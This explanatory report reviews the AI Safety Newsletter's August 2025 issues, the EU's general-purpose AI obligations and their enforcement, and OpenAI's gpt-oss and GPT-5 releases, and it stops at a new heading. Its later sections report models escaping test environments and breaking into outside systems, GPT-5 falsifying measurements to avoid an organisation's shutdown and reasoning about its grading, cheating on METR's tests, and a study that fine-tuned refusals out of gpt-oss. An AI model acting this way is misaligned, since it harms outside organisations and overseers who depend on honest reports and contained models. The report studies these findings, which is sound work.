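# The AI Safety Newsletter in August 2025: GPT-5, gpt-oss, the EU's general-purpose AI rules and Nvidia's H20 chips

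## The newsletter and its two issues of August 2025

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free newsletter on artificial intelligence (AI) and AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It is written for the general public, and every issue opens with a promise that readers need no technical background. In August 2025 the Center published two issues, number 61 on 12 August and number 62 on 27 August. Issue 61 is almost entirely about GPT-5, the model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released five days earlier. Issue 62 covers election money from the AI industry, the chatbot rules at Meta, which owns Facebook, and the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

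The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that does research, campaigns, and tries to get more people working on AI safety. In the notes to the audio edition of its *AI Safety Newsletter*, it describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI and lists advocacy for safety standards among its methods. In 2023 it issued an open letter on the risk of human extinction from AI. According to the Center's summary in the June 2026 newsletter, its 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that countries will deter one another from pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by threatening to attack aggressive development projects. CAIS also runs AI Frontiers, a site for expert commentary. In 2026 it appointed Devin Kim, formerly of Elon Musk's company xAI, to the new post of president and founded a Frontier Security Institute, as it announced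 in *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*.

The newsletter therefore comes from a participant in the debates it covers. Its writers openly recommend policies, grade governments' plans and refer readers to the Center's own papers.

The newsletter began as a weekly in the spring of 2023. The Center for AI Safety posted issues 7, 8 and 9 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 23 May, 30 May and 6 June of that year. The next 53 issues took until 27 August 2025, or about one every fifteen days, although the Center called the newsletter weekly in a job advertisement for an editor. The same advertisement said its readers ranged from researchers and policymakers to "concerned citizens".

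Issues 2 and 3 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had four authors each, according to the forum's list for the newsletter. By 2025 the writers were Corin Katzke and Dan Hendrycks, the machine-learning researcher who co-founded the Center. Katzke was already involved by mid-2024, since issues from then appear in GreaterWrong's *Corin Katzke*, a list of forum posts. Both men are named in the by-line of issue 62, which is copied in Longterm Wiki's *AI safety newsletter on Big Tech backing super PAC*.

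Each issue follows the same format. It opens with a short table of contents, followed by one to three stories. Most paragraphs in a story begin with a claim in bold, which the rest of the paragraph supports. Some of these bolded claims report news, and others give opinions, such as the suggestion in issue 62 that renting AI chips to China might be better than selling them. After the stories, brief items appear under the headings Government, Industry and Civil Society. Each item is usually a single sentence that links to a news report, a company announcement or a paper, and rarely includes any assessment. The issue ends by directing readers to the Center's X account, its strategy paper, its AI safety course and AI Frontiers. A narrated version is also available, which for issue 62 lasts about ten minutes.

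### The state of play at the end of July 2025

Issue 60 came out on 31 July and led with the AI Action Plan, which the White House had released on 23 July. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, asking for a way to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The officials responsible were science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. They set out several dozen policies under three aims: faster innovation, more American AI infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. Most were meant to speed up AI development and adoption, for instance through quicker permits for data centres and wider use in the federal government and the armed forces.

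The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025) nevertheless found "a surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" in the plan. It picked out eight policies, among them:

- research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), on control and on robustness
- a larger system of tests for AI models, with the government at the forefront of testing the most advanced ones for national security risks
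- federal capacity to respond to AI incidents
- stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, including checks on where the chips are
- investment in biosecurity.

The Center called these policies incomplete but "a great step in the right direction", and better than it might have expected from an administration that had shown a "rhetorical disregard" for AI safety. They were still proposals, published eight days earlier, and nobody could yet know how many of them the agencies would carry out.

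Its objections took up more space than its praise. One concerned the plan's proposal to keep federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while leaving them free to pass "prudent" laws. The Center judged this milder than the moratorium on state AI regulation that Senator Ted Cruz had failed to get through Congress, but pointed out that people define "burdensome" differently and that AI companies would have their own definition. Democrats in Congress and the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene had voiced concern about the effect on state laws. Another objection concerned political neutrality. The plan called for AI that "objectively reflects truth", and also told the federal standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. The Center thought that a policy in favour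 of objectivity could be good, but that this version could itself become a tool for promoting an ideology.

The Center was more guarded about open-weight models, whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. The Center thought it would be bad policy to encourage companies to release open-weight models with dangerous capabilities. It was reassured that the plan's details mostly concerned computing resources for academic researchers, who were unlikely to build frontier models. That reasoning did not address what companies might release without government support. Five days later, OpenAI published the two open-weight models known as gpt-oss.

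The Center also worried about exports. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wanted the United States to sell its "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, reasoning that buyers would otherwise turn to China. The Center saw this as a continued retreat from the Biden administration's efforts to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. It wrote that exports might strengthen the American position but could also put such capabilities in the hands of malicious actors if the buying countries lacked strong security standards.

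The Center's broadest criticism was of the plan's picture of AI as a race, in which the benefits are America's "to seize, or to lose". The Center answered that general-purpose technologies have tended to spread across borders, and that electricity and the internet enriched many countries besides those that led their development. This is a fair reply on economic benefits but a weaker one on military power, where one country's gain can be another's loss. The Center partly conceded this. It thought Washington's real motive was the balance of power with China, and accepted that there were reasons to support an American lead. It proposed managing the race rather than merely accelerating it. That passage links to an article in AI Frontiers and to the chapter on deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, so readers were getting the Center's own policy proposals along with its news.

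A brief item in the same issue covered exports of the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. Nvidia's chief executive had said that the United States had approved sales of the chip to China, and Reuters had reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 of them from the manufacturer TSMC. Such sales need an export licence, a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a given country. The Center for AI Safety praised tighter enforcement of chip controls in the issue's lead story but did not connect it to this loosening of the controls.

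The other main story in issue 60 was about what AI could do by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent, a system with its own virtual computer that could book flights, fill in spreadsheets and make purchases. The Center reported its scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The opening claim, in bold, was that the agent had achieved the best performance to date on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge. But in the figures underneath, xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher both without tools (25.4% against 23%) and with them (44.4% against 41.6%). The Center was more careful with OpenAI's report that the agent beat humans nearly half the time on an internal benchmark of economically important tasks, calling it "an incredible claim that has yet to be reproduced".

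It also drew on the agent's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. ChatGPT agent was the first system OpenAI treated as a "high" biological and chemical risk, which under the company's rules meant it could give non-experts meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatically monitoring its use and acting against users who broke the rules. Monitoring and enforcement depend on the developer running the model, but users can run their own copies of an open-weight model out of the developer's sight.

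The story ended with the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where experimental models from OpenAI and Google had each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both were reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. They were also general-purpose, unlike Google's silver-medal systems of the year before, which specialized in olympiad-style mathematics. OpenAI had let its model work for hours at a time.

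### What the August issues covered

The next issue followed twelve days later, with one full story, on GPT-5, and fourteen brief items, of which six were under Government, six under Industry and two under Civil Society. Issue 62 also has fourteen brief items, but they follow three full stories. Its lead story is about Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Both issues mention an arrangement for Nvidia and its rival AMD to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.

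| | Issue 61 | Issue 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 August 2025 | 27 August 2025 |
| Main stories | OpenAI's release of GPT-5 | Leading the Future and a Meta super PAC in California; Meta's chatbot rules and its AI reorganisation; China's turn against buying the H20 |
| gpt-oss | One line: OpenAI has released two open-weight models | No mention |
| H20 chips | One line: Nvidia has started shipping to China after US approval, despite security concerns in Chinese state media | Third main story |
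| 15% revenue share | One line, together with a possible sale of a downgraded Blackwell chip | Part of the H20 story |
| EU obligations from 2 August | No mention | No mention |

The item on gpt-oss in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* is five words long and links only to OpenAI's announcement. Readers could not learn from it whether the two models had the kind of dangerous capabilities that the 31 July warning about open-weight models was about. The item on the revenue share is longer but easy to misread, because it connects the 15% to a weaker version of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips, which Trump had said he might let the company sell. The H20 appears in a separate item under another heading. Issue 62 connects the 15% to the H20.

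The other brief items in issue 61 include an Illinois law against AI therapy, a proposed 100% tariff on imported semiconductors and charges against two people accused of shipping Nvidia chips to China without licences. Those in issue 62 include the US government's planned 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, a special session on Colorado's AI law and a £15 million British fund for alignment research, which had already appeared in issue 60.

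The larger omission is the European Union's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025, between issues 60 and 61. Neither August issue mentions them, though the Center had covered the subject in July. The lead story in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), published on 15 July, was the Code of Practice, the voluntary EU document that shows companies how to meet the obligations. Two brief items on 31 July reported that Meta had refused to sign the code and that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would join OpenAI, Mistral and probably Microsoft in signing it.

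On 24 September 2025, Katzke announced a departure for law school in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, and the Center advertised for a new writer. By June 2026 the lead writer was Laura Hiscott, a science communicator with a physics degree whom AI Frontiers' *Laura Hiscott* page lists as a staff writer. Hendrycks was still one of the authors. The *AI Safety Newsletter* came out about every two weeks and reached number 86 on 24 November 2026.

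## The EU obligations that began on 2 August 2025

Neither August issue covers these obligations, which come from the AI Act, a law the European Union adopted in June 2024 and is applying in stages. The stage that began on 2 August 2025 concerns providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other developers can build into their products. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

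### What the Act requires

Article 53 sets four duties for every provider. According to the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act
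- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

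This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable GPAI models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Issue 59 of the newsletter, however, treated the threshold as the definition of the category.

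Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission of them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which includes the 2026 amendments, keeps this deadline. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. Both came after the cutoff, so the duties applied from the day of release.

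### Where gpt-oss stood against the threshold

Whether gpt-oss crossed 10^25 operations matters, because the open-source exemption depends on it. OpenAI's model card says that training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. The rest of the calculation is the writer's own estimate. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and large training runs often achieve 30 to 50% of a chip's top speed. At 40%, the total is:

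2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 30% of the threshold. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed only about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. If OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the chips would have had to run at about two-thirds of their top speed to exceed the threshold, which is unlikely. A larger uncertainty is what the 2.1 million hours include. The Act's preamble also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, and if OpenAI used a bigger model for that, the total would be higher. On the published figure, though, gpt-oss-120b probably fell below the threshold. The smaller model needed just over a tenth of the hours, but its training also probably took more than 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

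OpenAI therefore probably did not have to give the authorities technical documentation for gpt-oss, but it did have to publish a summary of the training data. For GPT-5, which is not open-weight, it had to do both. The documents it published at launch only outline the data. The gpt-oss model card mentions trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. The GPT-5 system card lists broad sources such as the public internet, business partners and users. The AI Office's template calls for much more detail, including the main datasets and the web domains from which a provider took the most material.

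It is unclear whether OpenAI published fuller summaries separately. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a year later the Commission pressed providers that had published none, but does not name those providers.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how. This could leave developers unsure whether they were complying and regulators unsure what to accept, as the Center for AI Safety explained in issue 59. The EU published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, meant to settle such questions. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

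Those companies must write a framework for managing risk over a model's whole life and apply it at every major decision, such as a new release. Issue 59 described three steps. A company first identifies the risks its model might pose, paying special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk, for instance by testing the model, and may have to bring in outside evaluators if the model poses more risk than those already on the EU market. Finally, it decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, must add safeguards before going ahead. After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and send a first report on a serious incident within days. It may use other methods if it can show that they work at least as well.

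The company itself judges what is acceptable, so the Code depends heavily on regulators being able to check that judgement.

Issue 59 predicted that providers would follow the Code because regulators would assume that those that did were complying with the Act. This overstates the Code's legal benefit. Article 53 lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but only companies that follow European harmonised standards get a formal presumption of conformity. Providers still had a practical incentive to follow the Code, because a company that uses neither a code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

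The prediction was largely right about who would sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

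On 18 July 2025, three days after issue 59, Meta refused to sign the Code, though it remained bound by the Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

Signing also does not guarantee compliance. As Soares noted, Brussels acknowledged in 2026 that OpenAI, a signatory, had failed to file a report the Act required. The report would have covered an incident that May in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

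### Issue 59 and California's SB 53

Issue 59 forecast that the leading companies were very likely to follow the Code, and suggested that securing similar legislation in the United States therefore "may no longer be a priority for AI safety". The same issue reported in one sentence that the California state senator Scott Wiener had added transparency measures to an AI safety bill, SB 53.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, eleven weeks after issue 59. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Each violation carries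 a penalty of up to $1 million.

The newsletter soon gave the subject more weight. Issue 63, published while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, led with its passage through the legislature and said California would be the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI.

The July judgement had some merit, since SB 53 and the Code overlap. A company that had written a risk framework under the Code had already done much of the work SB 53 required. But issue 59 gave too little weight to enforcement. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the Commission could fine anyone under the GPAI rules. The argument also relied on companies voluntarily following the Code, and Meta had rejected it within days.

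### Enforcement in 2026

For the first year, the duties were binding but the European Commission could not enforce them. Providers had to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models, and it expected them to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff. The AI Office discussed with companies how they assessed and reduced risks, in what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Commission planned to continue these dialogues after the first year, and to use its new enforcement powers where dialogue was not enough.

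An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but left the GPAI duties largely unchanged. The Commission's online text of the Act marks the passages that the law changed, and none are marked in Article 53. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) confirms that the start date for enforcement did not change either. The law also widened the AI Office's responsibilities. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the office alone now supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, and many systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model.

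Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine.

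Few people were available to use these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said about 35 people worked on enforcement and argued that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

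The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The compliance team has roughly as many members. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step that might lead to formal investigations.

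Accounts differ on what the Commission asked. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described requests to providers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* links the figure of more than 30 companies to separate questions about copyright and training summaries. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions on Article 55. Most likely, many companies received the general questions and only a few received the ones on safety.

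By then the Commission had specific incidents to ask about. In July two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

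*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests but named no companies.

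Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all, and its wording supports both sides. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, countered that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so whether it applies to unreleased models is a complex question.

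EU jurisdiction is easier to argue for when the model involved is already on sale. It is hardest to argue for when a company uses the model only internally, even though such a model can still break into someone else's computers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did disclose to the AI Office, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code partly addresses this, but only for companies that have signed its safety chapter, which promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

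The Commission's strongest sanction is to take a model off the EU market, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has already shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. In early December 2026, the Commission's known enforcement steps against GPAI providers were still limited to requests for information.

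## OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5, 5 to 7 August

Issue 61 focused on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, and did not cover the company's gpt-oss models, released on 5 August.

### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model at 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller at 20.9 billion. Both use only a fraction of their parameters for each word fragment. OpenAI compressed them so that the larger fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip and the smaller on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both models handle only text, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell them.

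At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI had released in April. The larger gpt-oss model scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% and 60.7%. Both did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Without web search, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions wrongly and gpt-oss-20b 91%, compared with 75% for o4-mini.

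The gpt-oss models are also weaker than o4-mini at putting a developer's instructions above those of a user who tries to override them. This matters more in an open model, because developers who build on gpt-oss rely on it to do so. In one test, gpt-oss-120b kept to the developer's instructions 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, against 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI noted that developers could train the models further to resist override attempts.

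Early users disagreed about the quality of the gpt-oss models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, warned that many people were setting them up incorrectly, which could distort first impressions. He was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters, because he thought smaller open models carried less risk of misuse.

### The worst-case study

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and other people can train the safeguards away. Testing the model as released therefore gives little information about what a determined attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to measure this directly. They made private versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused dangerous requests, and trained these further to be as capable as possible in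 biology or in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

They then compared the altered models with o3 and with the best open-weight models already available, all of which were Chinese: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model in April 2025, and the company had judged it to be below its "High" risk level, which it later assigned to ChatGPT agent in biology.

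In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It was strong on written questions but fell well short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though its lead was often too small to distinguish from noise. In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already freely available but would not substantially advance it. Those findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

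OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same filtering. The filter did not make gpt-oss noticeably worse at the subject.

The study has several weaknesses. The team did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. The team also used fairly simple tools and small specialised datasets, so the study may understate what a better-equipped attacker could have got out of the model. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

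OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI later said it wanted advice on its own tests because repeating them would have taken too many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It declined, for example, to apply a stronger method of drawing out the model's abilities to every test, saying a full rerun would add little. METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, wrote that OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

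The deeper objection is to the idea of marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what is already available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they raised the level that gpt-oss had to exceed to count as an advance. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, risk can build up to a dangerous level even though no single release adds much. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

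gpt-oss was not, by OpenAI's measure, the kind of dangerous open model that the Center for AI Safety had warned about on 31 July. The study behind this judgement came out with the model, a week before issue 61, so the Center could have reported it.

In November 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* described a British warning of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Stronger open models than gpt-oss had appeared by then, so the report does not show that gpt-oss did harm. It does show a gap in OpenAI's 2025 approach, which mainly considered how capable a misused model could become, while the attackers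 of 2026 gained mostly from carrying out familiar kinds of attack at lower cost.

### The argument of issue 61

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". The Center for AI Safety disagreed, arguing that GPT-5 led in most respects but was no great jump over rival systems, or even over OpenAI's own recent models, and that nobody should have expected one. OpenAI had been releasing improvements since GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-5 combined them: step-by-step reasoning, web search and other tools, images, and a much longer memory within a conversation. The Center wrote that GPT-5 did look like a step change compared with the 2023 version of GPT-4.

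The Center described GPT-5 as two models, a fast one for most questions and a reasoning one for harder problems, and said the user's prompt determines which one answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also describes two models, and says a router chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions of both models take over when a user reaches a usage limit, and subscribers to the most expensive plan also got GPT-5 pro, which reasons for longer. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the series, argues that this packaging deliberately blurs what counts as the model.

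OpenAI's GPT-5 scores came from tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience, but most users' questions went to the fast model.

The Center also stated as fact that this fast model was an improved version of GPT-4o, the previous default in ChatGPT, and gave this as the reason GPT-5 lacked some of the gains in GPT-4.1, which could handle longer texts. The inference is plausible, but OpenAI did not say so. Its system card lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o, which describes the model's place in the product range, not how OpenAI built it.

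### Checking the scores

The Center claimed that GPT-5 had the best results to date on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified, and that it came second to xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of abstract visual puzzles. The published scores were much closer together than "state of the art" suggests.

| Test | GPT-5 | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 42% (GPT-5 pro) | 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy) |
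| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.3% | 24.5% (Grok 4) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 65.7% | 66.7% (Grok 4) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9% | 15.9% (Grok 4) |

The claim about Humanity's Last Exam holds only for scores without tools, which come from the benchmark's own leaderboard. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that, with tools, GPT-5 pro scored slightly below Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several copies of the model at once. The Center had itself published Grok 4 Heavy's score of 44.4% in issue 60.

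The lead on SWE-bench Verified is about two tasks, which is too small to mean much. OpenAI also ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, whereas Anthropic ran them all. GPT-5's score on the full set could be anywhere from about 71% to 76%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23. The Center added that GPT-5 did not improve on o3 in several other coding tests, which it did not name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) claimed a record score of 88% on another coding test, Aider polyglot.

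Two other claims are better supported. GPT-5 took first place on the text leaderboard of LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The figures on hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, also match OpenAI's. In hard health conversations, GPT-5's reasoning model hallucinated 1.6% of the time, against 12.9% for o3. OpenAI built the health benchmark and ran the test itself. OpenAI also found that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and with web search on, the reasoning model's answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

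The Center had a stake in two of the benchmarks it cited. It created Humanity's Last Exam with the data company Scale AI. It also praised GPT-5's lead on a new benchmark of long text-based games, which it did not name. The benchmark was TextQuests, which the Center's co-founder, Hendrycks, had published with Long Phan, Mantas Mazeika and Andy Zou less than two weeks earlier. The Center mentioned neither connection in Issue 61. There is no sign that these connections distorted the scores, and AI companies routinely report results on Humanity's Last Exam. But TextQuests was almost unknown, and readers deserved to know why it appeared beside the industry's standard tests.

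### The safety tests that issue 61 left out

The main story covers none of GPT-5's safety tests except those on hallucination, and this is the larger gap for a newsletter on AI safety. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as a "High" biological and chemical risk, as it had treated ChatGPT agent in July. The company had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. The safeguards were similar to the agent's. Outside partners, including the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, took part in 5,000 hours of attempts to get round them.

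OpenAI also tested for deception, such as claiming to have finished an impossible task. In a sample of conversations representative of ChatGPT use, it found deception in 2.1% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model, down from 4.8% for o3. In another test, researchers removed the images from questions about images, and o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

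Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, ran its own tests on GPT-5 before the release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of cases across 24 test settings, about half o3's rate of 5.12%. But GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one test, where honest measurements could lead regulators to shut down the organisation the model worked for. GPT-5 falsified the measurements 3% of the time, and 21% of the time when the instructions stressed that nothing but its goal mattered. o3 did so in about 1% of cases even with that emphasis. GPT-5 also reasoned about how the test would be graded in 48% of cases, and Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in tests than elsewhere.

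METR estimated how long a task GPT-5 could complete alone. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, shows that GPT-5's performance was uneven. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

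METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating on the tests, but indicated that the model was unlikely to be deliberately hiding its abilities. METR judged that GPT-5 and models developed slightly further along the same lines were unlikely to pose catastrophic risks by automating AI research or by copying themselves and escaping control. These findings would have strengthened the Center's argument because they came from outside OpenAI and described a model that was better than its predecessor, but not dramatically so.

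### Was progress slowing?

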